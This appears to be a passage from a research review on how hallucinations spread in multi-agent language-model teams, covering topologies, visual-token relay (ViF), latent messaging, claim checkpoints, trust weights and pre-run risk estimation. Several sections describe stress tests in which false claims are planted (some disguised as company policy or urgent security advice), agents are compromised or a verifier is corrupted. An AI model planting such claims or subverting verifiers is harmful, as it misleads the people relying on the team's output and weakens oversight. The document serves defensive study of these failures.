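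*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar weakness in small models acting as judges of answers. Three copies of Qwen3-4B with different degrees of randomness reached 87.0 percent accuracy after debate, compared with 87.8 percent for a single copy. The copies kept the correct verdict when all three started with it, but when they disagreed at the start, the correct judge gave up its verdict during debate in 35 to 40 percent of cases. Replacing two of the copies with weaker models lowered accuracy to 84.5 percent.

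Agents can sometimes correct a shared mistake. *MAD-Fact* (2025), which uses debate to check factual claims in long texts, describes a case in which the agents' initial consensus was wrong. One agent reconsidered in the second round, and the group eventually reached the right answer. In another case, two correct agents persuaded a third. These examples don't establish how often such corrections happen.

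### Structure and performance in MacNet

In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian and colleagues tested whether more connections and more agents improve answers. They used MacNet, their framework in which a critic on every connection requests revisions, and ran GPT-3.5 agents on general-knowledge questions, programming, software design and writing. Average quality across these tasks was 0.652 for random structures, 0.632 for fully connected ones, 0.627 for stars, 0.608 for chains, 0.602 for trees and 0.563 for layered structures. A single agent that reasoned step by step scored 0.576.

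This ranking resembles how Yu and colleagues' image teams ranked by accuracy on POPE, and the extra critics may again explain part of the dense teams' advantage.

The results behind these averages vary widely by task. Layered teams answered only 28 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 68 percent for fully connected teams, but they scored higher in writing, with 0.718 against 0.553. In programming, the single agent beat all six structures. Qian and colleagues credit repeated revision with reducing hallucinations, but their scores measure overall quality, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false claims.

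They also ran networks of more than a thousand agents and found that quality followed a logistic curve as agents were added, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. But the comparison of structures above used only about four actors per team, so it doesn't show which structure is best for a large network. On other tasks, quality may also stop improving with far fewer agents. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that performance peaked at seven.

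### Conditions for correction

Communication both repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right beforehand, c the chance that communication corrects a wrong answer, and l the chance that it spoils a right one. The share of right answers afterward is

a(1 − l) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if c/l is greater than a/(1 − a). Agents that are right half the time benefit as long as a wrong answer is more likely to change than a right one. At 80 percent accuracy, a wrong answer must be four times as likely to change, and at 95 percent, nineteen times.

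Indiscriminate persuasion can therefore do more harm to accurate agents. This may help explain the best-supported pattern in Kim and colleagues' study, where adding agents brought diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of a task's problems. The same arithmetic applies to atomic claims. In Jamshidi's five-round experiments, only 6.5 percent of claims were hallucinated, so a false claim would have to be about 14 times as likely to change as a true one for the exchange to help.

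Agents are more likely to correct each other when their errors are independent. An agent that would have misread the chart in the same way has no reason to object to the figure of 80 million. Debate preserves some independence by having each agent answer before it reads the others' answers, but later rounds reduce it. In a sequential cascade, the second agent sees the first answer before it gives its own, so its own reading of the chart may not be independent.

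An agent without access to the evidence can check only whether a message contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues estimated how much coordination reduced uncertainty about whether the team would succeed. In financial analysis, where agents searched different sources, the reduction averaged 1.4 bits in successful attempts and 0.4 bits in failures. In web browsing, the reduction was not significantly related to the team's advantage. Messages seem to help most when they contain information the receiver didn't already have and can verify.

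A checker should also be better at judging claims than the writers are at making them. The weaker judges in *SLMJury* lowered the accuracy of a stronger one, and a majority vote counts a weak agent's answer as much as a strong one's. But a strong checker can't make up for poor research. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized web-browsing teams, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers in all three model families, with success rates of 42 and 37 percent for Claude models. A coordinator can reject a badly supported answer, but it may not be able to supply a page the workers failed to find.

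The origin of the error also matters. In the sequential cascades, communication reduced the models' own errors, which are probably easier to correct than those of an agent told to defend a falsehood, as in *NetSafe*. But natural errors are harder to correct when several agents share them. A team might quickly reject a planted figure of 80 million when the chart is clear, yet agree on 80 million without anyone planting it when the bar is blurry enough to mislead every agent.

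## Passing visual evidence between agents

If later agents rely more on a written description than on the image, one remedy is to give them some of the earlier agent's visual evidence along with its words. Yu and colleagues' method, ViF (short for "visual flow"), passes a few vision tokens from each agent to the next, which still receives the whole image and the written message.

### How ViF works

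ViF first tracks the attention that each vision token receives from layer to layer and keeps the tokens whose attention has a single peak in the middle layers. With the threshold that Yu and colleagues chose, about 2.3 percent of vision tokens qualify. In the revenue case, these should be the tokens that cover the 2025 bar.

The vision encoder produced these tokens without knowing the question. ViF therefore runs them through a small transformer block together with the instruction:

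R̂ = f(R ⊕ I)[: n].

Here R is the sequence of n selected tokens, I is the sequence of instruction tokens, and ⊕ joins the two end to end. The block f mixes information between them, and [: n] keeps only the first n outputs, which correspond to the selected tokens. The result, R̂, is as long as R but reflects the instruction. ViF inserts R̂ into the next agent's input between the vision tokens and the instruction, and preserves the information about each token's position in the image.

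ViF also changes how the model distributes its attention. In the middle layers, the weight of token i becomes

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where sᵢ is the token's attention score, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is a setting known as the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives ordinary attention. Yu and colleagues use 0.8, which widens the differences. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would normally share attention 73 to 27, but at 0.8 they share it 78 to 22.

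Next, ViF takes a tenth of the attention that goes to instruction tokens and to inactive vision tokens, which receive little attention throughout. It divides this among the other vision tokens in proportion to the attention they already receive. For example, if instruction tokens receive 60 percent of the attention, inactive vision tokens 5 percent and the other vision tokens 10 percent, ViF moves 6.5 percentage points, which raises the other vision tokens to 16.5 percent. In the deep layers, where removing vision tokens had done little harm, ViF instead moves attention from the image to the instruction.

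Since the next agent already has the image, the relayed tokens mainly indicate which parts of it mattered to the previous agent. They could mislead the next agent if the previous one looked at the wrong bar. The instruction tokens also include earlier agents' messages, so the transformer block could mix a false claim into what is supposed to be visual evidence.

### Models that hide their attention scores

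Many recent models use FlashAttention, a faster method of computing attention that never stores the scores. For these models, ViF selects tokens by their keys. A key is the vector that the model compares with other tokens' queries to work out attention scores, and its length, or L₂ norm, is

‖k‖ = √(k₁² + k₂² + … + k_d²),

where k₁ to k_d are its d components. ViF treats tokens with longer keys as more prominent. More than 70 percent of the initial selection overlaps between the two methods, but the key norm picks fewer tokens, so ViF adds some of their neighbors in the image. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the substitute scored 93.1 on POPE and 55.5 on HallBench, almost the same as selection by attention, with 93.3 and 55.7.

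This is surprising because, in a model that reads the image before the question, the vision tokens' keys don't depend on the question. The key norm should then select the same tokens whether the question is about a dog or a streetlight. Selecting evidence relevant to the question may therefore matter less than Yu and colleagues' explanation suggests, although the transformer block still adds the question afterward.

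The substitute is also only for selecting tokens. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they shift attention between tokens in models that don't store the scores.

### Results in four structures and over twenty turns

ViF raised average benchmark performance by a relative 2.4 to 3.8 percent for six models with about 7 billion parameters. For four models with 13 to 34 billion parameters, which Yu and colleagues tested only in fully connected teams, the relative gain was 3.6 to 4.4 percent. For example, a fully connected team of LLaVA-NeXT-7B agents improved from 91.0 to 93.3 on POPE and from 53.1 to 55.7 on HallBench.

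Snowballing scores fell much more. The table gives them for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, with the last column averaged over five hallucination benchmarks.

| Structure | POPE, without and with ViF | HallBench, without and with ViF | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 21.5 → 13.9 | 36.4 → 21.3 | 33.6% |
| Linear | 25.7 → 16.4 | 40.2 → 24.8 | 35.8% |
| Random | 23.4 → 15.0 | 42.5 → 25.6 | 36.5% |
| Fully connected | 29.1 → 17.0 | 47.4 → 27.8 | 39.8% |

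Fully connected teams gained the most from ViF but still had the worst scores of the four structures. On HallBench, ViF narrowed the gap between them and layered teams from 11.0 to 6.5 points.

Yu and colleagues designed the snowballing score, and it improved far more than the answers did. On HallBench, the fully connected team's snowballing score fell by 41 percent, but the points it missed on the benchmark fell by only 6 percent, from 46.9 to 44.3. On POPE, the snowballing score fell by 42 percent and the missed points by 26 percent. ViF may make intermediate messages and wrong answers less wrong while correcting comparatively few final answers. For someone who uses only the final answer, the reduction in missed points is the more relevant measure.

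ViF's benefit depends on the number of turns. With one agent, ViF barely improved on the base model and did worse than some methods built for single models. With ViF, performance kept rising through turn 20 instead of falling after about five turns. This suggests that ViF addresses a problem in the exchange between agents rather than just making each agent better at reading images. ViF teams also recovered better after Yu and colleagues inserted a partly masked or entirely wrong image during turns 2 to 4.

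ViF adds little time or computation at inference. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it added about 0.3 seconds per question, an increase of 8 to 13 percent, and used 5 to 12 percent more computation. For the 34-billion-parameter version, both increases were below 4 percent. These figures exclude training.

### Relay tokens, attention shifts and extra training

To find out which parts of ViF matter, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time from fully connected teams of LLaVA-NeXT-7B agents.

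| Version | POPE | MMHal-Bench | HallBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 91.0 | 47.9 | 53.1 |
| Full ViF | 93.3 | 51.1 | 55.7 |
| ViF without attention reallocation | 91.9 | 49.6 | 54.2 |
| ViF with only a quarter of the relay tokens | 91.7 | 49.1 | 54.1 |

Both the relay tokens and the attention shifts seem to contribute. But Yu and colleagues never removed all the relay tokens, so it is unclear how well ViF would work without passing any visual evidence.

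ViF's results might instead come from its training. ViF is trained in two stages, and the second updates the language model as well as the new transformer block. Yu and colleagues don't report results for a team that had the same training but exchanged only text.

There is some indirect evidence that training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The small gain with one agent suggests that the trained model is only slightly better by itself. Yu and colleagues also tried passing on other visual features. Averaging neighboring vision tokens into fewer ones lowered the HallBench score to 46.7, well below the team without a remedy, and relaying whole objects outlined by a segmentation model gave 53.4. If these versions were trained the same way as ViF, the choice of tokens affected the score considerably.

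ViF also depends heavily on its settings. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to the ordinary value of 1 lowered the HallBench score to 52.8, and setting the share of attention moved in the middle layers to zero lowered it to 48.2. Both scores are below the untreated team's. The second result is hard to reconcile with another ablation, in which the team scored 54.4 without reallocation in the middle layers. Yu and colleagues compared settings on the same benchmarks they used to report ViF's success, so the gains could be smaller on new tasks.

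The tests cover models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. ViF requires access to a model's tokens and attention, so developers who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

### Single-model methods in a team

Many methods reduce hallucination in a single vision-language model. Yu and colleagues applied five of them to fully connected teams of LLaVA-NeXT-7B agents. One was MemVR, which Jiang and colleagues also tested. Another, VISTA, steers a model's internal states toward visual information. The other three, FarSight, DeCo and TAME, change a model's attention or the way it chooses words.

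The published averages for these five methods count a drop in CHAIR's hallucination rate as a loss, although a lower rate is better. The "average change" column below corrects this and covers CHAIR and the four benchmarks shown.

| Method | POPE | AMBER | MMHal-Bench | HallBench | Average change | Change in snowballing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 91.0 | 89.4 | 47.9 | 53.1 | – | – |
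| MemVR | 90.5 | 88.9 | 44.8 | 49.2 | −3.4% | +18.4% |
| VISTA | 91.2 | 90.5 | 46.3 | 50.7 | −1.5% | +3.1% |
| FarSight | 91.9 | 91.0 | 47.4 | 51.9 | +0.3% | −5.4% |
| DeCo | 91.3 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 50.4 | −0.6% | −3.8% |
| TAME | 91.4 | 91.9 | 46.5 | 49.9 | −0.7% | −3.7% |
| ViF | 93.3 | 92.7 | 51.1 | 55.7 | +4.4% | −39.8% |

Four of the five methods did worse on average than no remedy, and MemVR and VISTA also made snowballing worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods change attention or word choice but still rely on text to carry visual information, which strengthens the preference for text. This could explain why the methods fail to stop hallucinations from spreading, but not why they make results worse, since a team with no remedy relies on text too. It also doesn't explain why all but MemVR improved results on POPE and AMBER, while all five lowered them on the two harder benchmarks.

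Poorly matched settings are a simpler explanation. The five methods were built for a single model, and Yu and colleagues don't report adjusting them for long exchanges, whereas they tuned ViF on fully connected teams of the same model. ViF also requires training, which the other methods don't. The single-model methods may still be useful alongside ViF, because most of them further improved results on POPE when combined with it.

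### Cheaper changes to what agents read

A simpler remedy is for each agent to record its own reading of the image before it sees any messages. This needs no training and works with closed models. Reminding an agent to use the image is a weaker remedy, since Zhong and colleagues found that such a reminder didn't help once the model had read a false description.

Yu and colleagues did not compare ViF with a look-first team. If such a team did as well as ViF, the order in which agents receive evidence would matter more than how they receive it. If it did better in early turns but still declined by turn 20, the accumulated text would be a more likely cause. Another useful control would be to relay randomly chosen vision tokens, with the same training, to test whether ViF's selection matters or any repetition of the image helps.

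*Dual Latent Memory for Visual Multi-agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same first author, did test a simple change to the messages, in which agents passed on only their conclusions instead of their complete outputs. The teams ran on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and were tested on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. When agents passed on their complete outputs, accuracy peaked at three turns, fell below a single agent's from the sixth turn, and was 3.8 percent lower than a single agent's at turn 10. When they passed on only their conclusions, accuracy stayed 0.5 to 1.1 percent higher than a single agent's.

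Much of the decline may therefore be avoidable without passing any visual evidence between agents. Cutting the messages reduces both the amount of text and the number of false descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two causes the decline.

### Pointing to the evidence in the image

Agents can also show where in the image they found their evidence. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in EAGLE, a method that needs no training. Three different vision-language models first answer independently. Each draws boxes around the relevant parts of the image and states in one claim how those parts support its answer.

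The exchange ends if the answers agree, the boxes overlap enough, and a small language model judges the claims compatible. Otherwise, the agents see each other's answers and boxes and examine the image again. If they still disagree, EAGLE gives priority to the most common answer whose supporting agents point to the same evidence.

In a pilot study on 300 questions, all three agents gave the same answer 192 times. That answer was right 86 percent of the time when their boxes matched and 78 percent of the time when they didn't. We would expect this difference if shared evidence makes agreement more trustworthy, but with so few questions it could be chance.

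The main results are stronger. Across six benchmarks, EAGLE averaged 72.7 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for debate followed by a vote among the same models and 66.4 percent for the best single-model method. Debate also starts with agents answering alone, so an independent first look can't by itself explain EAGLE's lead. On four of the benchmarks, removing the boxes but keeping the written descriptions of the evidence lowered the average from 80.7 to 77.5 percent. One round of revision worked best, and further rounds reduced accuracy.

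In one case, two agents correctly answered that a backpack was gray, while the third answered white because it had mistaken a nearby chair for the backpack. After seeing the others' boxes, it looked again and corrected its answer. A person could check the same boxes. The study measures final accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a false claim spread from one agent to another. Matching boxes wouldn't expose the error in the revenue case if all three agents pointed to the right bar but misread its height.

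### Internal states in place of text

Other researchers pass on a model's internal states, which can contain details missing from its text. *Latent-Lens* (Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris, 2026) connects a small vision-language model to a language model that can't see images. The method condenses the first model's hidden states into three vectors, translates them into the second model's format and places them before the question. On CLEVR, which asks about shapes and positions in computer-generated scenes, the pair scored 81.0 percent, compared with 58.3 percent when the first model sent text.

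Shahdloo and colleagues gave the receiving model the same kind of additional training in both cases, a control that the ViF experiments lack. But the text condition was at a disadvantage because its prompt asked the first model for only a word or short phrase. How much agents lose by communicating in text depends partly on what they are asked to write. Asking for one or two sentences of visual evidence raised accuracy on CLEVR to 69.5 percent, which closed about half the gap. On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.8 to 58.2 percent, while internal states gave 65.4 percent.

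*LAVE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to long videos without training. A planner decides which part of a video to inspect, and a tool views those frames and reports back in text. LAVE also saves the tool's internal visual states with their timestamps. When the planner chooses its next step, LAVE adds the saved states that seem relevant but that the text didn't cover. With Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on the benchmark Video-MME rose from 59.0 to 62.8 percent. On another benchmark, the share of the planner's searches that found the part of the video containing the answer rose from 65.6 to 72.8 percent, with almost the same number of tool calls.

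Replacing the visual states with random noise lowered accuracy on Video-MME to 49.3 percent. That figure and its breakdown by video length match 34 correct answers out of 69, so the test probably used few questions. Noise is also an easy comparison to beat. Substituting real visual states from the wrong moment in the video would test more directly whether the planner uses their content.

The follow-up to ViF comes closest to addressing the problem of long exchanges. Its method, L²-VMAS, gives all agents access to two shared stores, one for image features at three levels of detail and one for internal states from earlier agents' reasoning. When an agent's prediction of what to write next becomes uncertain, the system inserts relevant entries from one of the stores. Training changes only the memory components and leaves the base models unchanged.

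Across five models, L²-VMAS used 21 to 45 percent fewer tokens than teams that exchanged text and improved average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.4 percent. With Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a text-based team did slightly worse than a single agent, at 75.1 versus 75.6 percent, while L²-VMAS reached 77.8 percent. Visual evidence accounts for only part of the improvement. On MMBench, removing the store of images lowered the score by 0.8 points, and removing the store of reasoning lowered it by 2.1. Yu and colleagues did not compare L²-VMAS with ViF or measure snowballing. A false belief could also spread through the store of reasoning, as it can through text.

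Internal states are hard to share between different models because each model represents information in its own way. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) uses a trained adapter to help the receiver interpret another agent's hidden states. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) translates messages into a common format and writes them into the part of the receiver's input normally reserved for image tokens. Six different models then need six encoders and six decoders, instead of 30 separate translators to cover every pair in both directions. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), the method improved average accuracy on nine reasoning benchmarks and saved time in most settings. Although these messages enter through the image input, they carry the sender's reasoning rather than evidence from an image.

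Shahdloo and colleagues point out that such messages are harder to inspect than text. If the reader passes on a vector that leads the analyst to assume revenue of 80 million, no one can find that figure by reading the exchange. Sending text alongside the vectors, as ViF and LAVE do, leaves a readable record, but the text may not contain everything that influenced the next agent.

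## Checking claims, weighting trust and changing connections

When agents exchange text, developers can check a claim before the next agent reads it, give less weight to the agent that wrote it, or change which agents receive it. Unlike ViF, these methods also work with closed models.

### A checkpoint between agents

Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents without changing the communication structure. It splits every message into atomic claims and records each claim's author, time and relation to earlier claims. A small language-inference model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares each new claim with claims the program has already confirmed.

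If the confirmed claims imply the new one, the program labels it green and releases it. If they contradict it, the program labels it red and returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. The program labels all other claims yellow. In the revenue case, the reader's figure of 80 million dollars is red if the record already contains the correct 60 million, and yellow if the record has no figure for 2025.

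What happens to yellow claims depends on the policy:

- The low-intervention policy passes them on with a note that they are uncertain, and never adds them to the confirmed record.
- The balanced policy verifies them if they come from an agent that combines, summarizes or decides, and otherwise only adds the note.
- The strict policy verifies all of them.

The program verifies a claim by searching a knowledge base and prompting GPT-4o-mini to judge it. Authors get a limited number of rewrites. The program then removes any claim that is still red, so that the team doesn't get stuck.

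The method depends on an accurate record. If the program wrongly confirms 80 million, it will treat the correct figure as a contradiction and ask whoever wrote that figure to change it.

### How well the checkpoint worked

Xie and colleagues tested the program on teams in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, planting one claim in each run. They compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it, and with two existing safeguards. AGrail replaces whole messages that it judges unsafe, and a control-flow guard blocks unexpected routes between agents. The token counts and times are averages over runs with a usable, uninfected result.

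| Method | Final output uninfected | Usable and uninfected | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Low-intervention policy | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced policy | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict policy | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The program prevents final infection in an average of at least 89 percent of runs, but a third of the runs used plainly worded claims, which rarely spread even without a defense. For the disguised claims alone, the averages are 86, 90 and 93 percent for the three policies and only 6 percent for self-reflection. The weakest result was 58 percent, for the low-intervention policy in LangGraph when the claim was disguised as company policy. When the claim was disguised as urgent security advice, all three policies prevented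 77 percent of infections in LangGraph, so stricter checking made no difference there.

AGrail and the control-flow guard stopped many infections but rarely left a usable result. Sending individual claims back to the agent that wrote them preserves more of the work than discarding a whole message or blocking a route.

Detecting a false claim achieved little unless the program also blocked it. With detection but no blocking, only 3.1 percent of final outputs were uninfected, compared with 2.2 percent with no defense, although the team used almost five times as many tokens.

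This makes the success of the low-intervention policy puzzling. It never verifies a yellow claim, so it can block only claims that contradict the confirmed record, and it cannot confirm new facts. The record probably began with trusted facts that contradicted many of the planted claims. A developer without such facts about the chart may get much less protection from this policy.

### False alarms and the price of checking

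Xie and colleagues don't report how often the program returned or removed true claims, or any results for teams without a planted claim. There were almost as many usable outputs as uninfected ones, which suggests that false alarms rarely ruined a run.

The inference model wrongly labeled 2.3 percent of unsupported claims green, compared with 20.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The published percentages fit a test of only 52 claims, 8 of them supported, and imply that the inference model recognized only half of the supported ones. At best, the other half would be labeled yellow and require verification under the strict policy.

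*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the price of such checks. Each later agent has a fixed budget of b tokens, divided among a summary of earlier work (o), its own writing (bₐ), the verifier (oᵥ) and one retry (bᵣ):

o + bₐ + oᵥ + bᵣ = b.

A check is worthwhile only if it prevents more failures than the agent would by spending the same tokens on its own work. Even a verifier that catches nearly every error can therefore do harm if it leaves the agent too few tokens for that work.

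Checking only some cases saves money, but the choice of cases matters. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) compares checking close votes with checking the same number of votes at random. Kurni acknowledges that a rule that checks only close votes would miss a mistake that most of the agents share.

### Trust weights and isolation

Jamshidi combines claim verification with judgments about the agents themselves. Each agent has a trust weight

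wᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + λHᵢ(t − 1)),

where Hᵢ(t − 1) is the share of its claims that were hallucinated in the previous round and λ sets the severity of the penalty. If λ is 5, an agent without hallucinations has a weight of 1, one with a rate of 20 percent has 0.5, and one with 60 percent has 0.25. The agents' weighted votes decide the final answer. Three agents with weights of 0.25 that say 80 million would lose to one fully trusted agent that says 60 million.

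A trust weight applies to everything an agent writes. An agent with one false claim in twenty keeps a weight of 0.8, which applies to the false claim as much as to the true ones. The weight also changes a round late, when other agents may already have adopted the claim.

The defense also isolates agents, disabling any whose hallucination rate exceeds a threshold τ. The table shows what each part achieved under attack.

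| Defense | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 11.8% | 1.34 |
| Isolation only | 82.9% | 10.4% | 1.26 |
| Trust weights only | 83.6% | 9.7% | 1.23 |
| Verification only | 84.4% | 8.9% | 1.18 |
| Trust weights and verification | 85.3% | 8.3% | 1.14 |
| All three | 86.7% | 7.2% | 1.08 |

Verification alone accounts for 63 percent of the full reduction in hallucination. Even with all three parts, hallucination grew slightly over the five rounds.

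The separate contributions are hard to interpret. Trust weights and isolation both rely on hallucination rates obtained by checking claims, so neither really works without that step. In the published algorithm, the weights affect only the final vote, so they could not have changed what the agents wrote. Yet the hallucination rate in the agents' messages fell, so the tested system presumably used the weights elsewhere too.

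The full defense used 3,384 tokens per question, 10 percent more than an undefended team. Verification alone used 3,640, probably because it left every agent running. The cost table lists a hallucination rate of 8.1 percent for the full defense, not 7.2 percent.

The defense lowered the amplification factor in all three structures, from 1.18 to 0.94 in the ring, from 1.37 to 1.01 in the fully connected team and from 1.45 to 1.12 in the scale-free one. A fully connected team with the defense hallucinated less than a ring without it (7.3 versus 9.1 percent). Developers who need dense communication may therefore do better to add checks than to remove connections.

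### The isolation threshold

A low threshold removes more false claims but also silences more agents, along with whatever they had right.

| Threshold τ | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Agents disabled (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84.1% | 6.1% | 1.92 |
| 0.20 | 86.7% | 7.2% | 1.21 |
| 0.30 | 85.4% | 8.9% | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 83.9% | 10.4% | 0.31 |

Accuracy was highest at 0.20, although 0.10 produced fewer hallucinations. A team that only needs to avoid false statements might choose the lower value.

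Short messages make the rule erratic. The agents averaged 2.7 claims per message, and one false claim among three gives a rate of 33 percent. If the verifier wrongly flags 4.1 percent of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a message with three true claims has a 12 percent chance of at least one false alarm. At a threshold of 0.20, a single false alarm in such a message would disable an accurate agent, unless the system averages the rate over several messages.

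### When the verifier fails

Jamshidi also corrupted the verifier so that it tended to accept false claims. Without the defense, this led to an amplification factor of 1.45 and a hallucination rate of 16.4 percent, compared with 1.28 and 12.8 percent when one agent was compromised, and 1.12 and 9.7 percent when two agents coordinated their false claims.

However, the attacks differed in size. The verifier attack injected 3,140 false claims, the single agent 2,720 and the coordinated pair 2,185, which matches the order of harm. Jamshidi's tests of different attack strengths allow a rough correction. Interpolating between them gives expected factors of about 1.32 for an attack the size of the verifier's and 1.26 for one the size of the single agent's, so size explains over a third of the gap between these two attacks. The corrupted verifier still seems to have done more harm than its number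 of false claims would suggest.

One reason may be that agents can object to another agent's false claim but lose their reason to object once a verifier approves it. Under the verifier attack, agents adopted more false claims in the second round than in the first, while under the other two attacks they adopted fewer.

Random errors can make the defense useless even if the verifier hasn't been corrupted. When Jamshidi randomly changed 20 percent of the verifier's decisions, the hallucination rate rose from 7.2 to 10.1 percent. With 30 percent changed, the rate was 11.9 percent, about the same as with no defense, and with 40 percent changed it was 14.2 percent, worse than no defense. Systematic errors could do harm at lower error rates if the verifier and the agents tend to accept the same false claims.

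The defense reportedly still cut the hallucination rate from 16.4 to 9.2 percent when the verifier was corrupted. It isn't clear how, since all parts of the defense depend on verified claims.

### How many connections to keep

Removing connections limits the spread of both errors and corrections. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents on general-knowledge questions. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the team of agents had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 that the team had answered incorrectly.

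Connecting agents in a chain reduced the effect of a wrong answer by up to 19 percent compared with connecting every agent to every other. Full connection increased the effect of a right answer by 10.5 percent compared with a chain. Accuracy was highest when the network was moderately dense.

These percentages probably understate both effects, because the score divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of connections. If the changed answers were spread evenly across the agents, reversing that division suggests that one agent's answer, right or wrong, changed the team's answer about twice as often in the fully connected team as in the chain.

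Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ask whether any number of connections can satisfy both needs. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of its k neighbors, and needs at least k* neighbors to reach a target accuracy. An agent with a false claim exposes each neighbor to it τ times on average, and each exposure leads to adoption with probability q. The claim dies out early if qτk is below 1, so the usable range is

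k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ).

If agents are right 65 percent of the time, each needs 16 neighbors to reach a target of 90 percent. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, the upper limit is 25 neighbors, so a team can be both accurate and resistant. With q = 2/3, the limit falls to 12.5 and no structure meets both requirements. The model assumes that agents' answers are independent, so the range would narrow further if agents made the same mistakes.

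The upper limit also assumes that each added connection increases an agent's total influence. If an agent instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its recipients, the model's early growth factor is the same at every density.

Niu and colleagues tested part of the theory with six grok-4.3 agents on 36 invented tasks. A planted claim immediately persuaded an average of 0.67 agents in a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbors, and 1.67 in a fully connected team. In 12 tasks that they ran to the end, the claim reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in each of the other two networks.

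The prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. Two of the six private sources were less reliable than a peer's report, so a third of the exposed agents always adopted the claim. The experiment shows how connections increase exposure, but not how readily agents believe each other's hallucinations.

### Pruned and learned structures

Automated methods can choose which connections and agents to keep. The best setting in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removed 25 percent of connections and 20 percent of agents. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 89.6 to 90.7 percent and used 25 percent fewer tokens. Removing 40 percent of agents cut token use by 43 percent but lowered average accuracy to 88.7 percent, with a 6.5-point drop in programming. The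 removed agents may have included some that checked the code.

Removing more connections doesn't always save more tokens. With the same share of agents removed, cutting half the connections saved fewer tokens than cutting a quarter, partly because the total also depends on the length of the remaining messages.

*GoAgent* (2026) builds communication structures from ready-made groups of agents. It used 17 percent fewer tokens than the best earlier method while keeping accuracy high. For tasks with images and text, *M³Prune* (2026) gradually removes weak connections within and between the two types of agents. It was more accurate than two advanced systems and used far fewer tokens than they did, though somewhat more than simpler teams. It also held up better than fixed structures when some agents were compromised.

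These methods mainly optimize accuracy and cost, so a better score doesn't show that fewer false claims spread. Learned structures may be no better than random ones. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* found that two earlier methods, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, did no better than random graphs of moderate density. Any new method should therefore have to beat random removal of the same number of connections.

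### Estimating risk before a run

Developers could also look for weak points before any agent writes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, introduce HalluProp, which estimates each agent's risk from its role description, the question and the connections. It learns from earlier runs how well a role fits a question and how easily errors pass between particular agents. It then combines the two in the formula

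hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) Π(1 − tⱼᵢhⱼ),

where πᵢ is agent i's risk of making its own error, hⱼ is the total risk of a sender j, and tⱼᵢ is the probability that an error passes from j to i. If an analyst has a risk of its own of 10 percent and reads one agent with a risk of 40 percent, and half of that agent's errors pass on, the analyst's total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 percent. HalluProp repeats the calculation a few times so that risk can travel along several connections.

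In tests with three to seven agents, when an agent that later made an error was compared with one that didn't, the first had the higher estimated risk 84.6 percent of the time. The estimate took less than a second. GUARDIAN, a method that analyzes the messages themselves, took 53 seconds because it had to wait for the team to finish.

Lin and colleagues then used the estimates to intervene. Cutting the riskiest agent's outgoing connections gave an average accuracy of 63.6 percent, almost the same as GUARDIAN's 63.5. Keeping the agent connected but giving it the role of a cautious fact-checker raised accuracy to 67.6 percent, so cutting an agent off evidently also loses something useful.

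However, many of the agents had deliberately vague, irrelevant or misleading roles. Rewriting the riskiest role may just have undone this sabotage, and a team with sensible roles would have less to gain. The models were also old, with GPT-4o the strongest. HalluProp could detect that a chart reader had been given a poet's instructions, but not predict that a well-instructed reader would misread a particular bar.

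### Placing checks at hubs

Xie and colleagues' balanced policy, which verifies uncertain claims from the central roles, offers some evidence for checking hubs first. In LangGraph's star, when the planted claim was presented as company policy, the balanced policy prevented 86 percent of infections. The strict policy, which verifies uncertain claims from every role, prevented 85 percent, and the low-intervention policy prevented 58 percent. The balanced policy added as much overhead as the strict one, which suggests that most of the uncertain claims came from the central roles.

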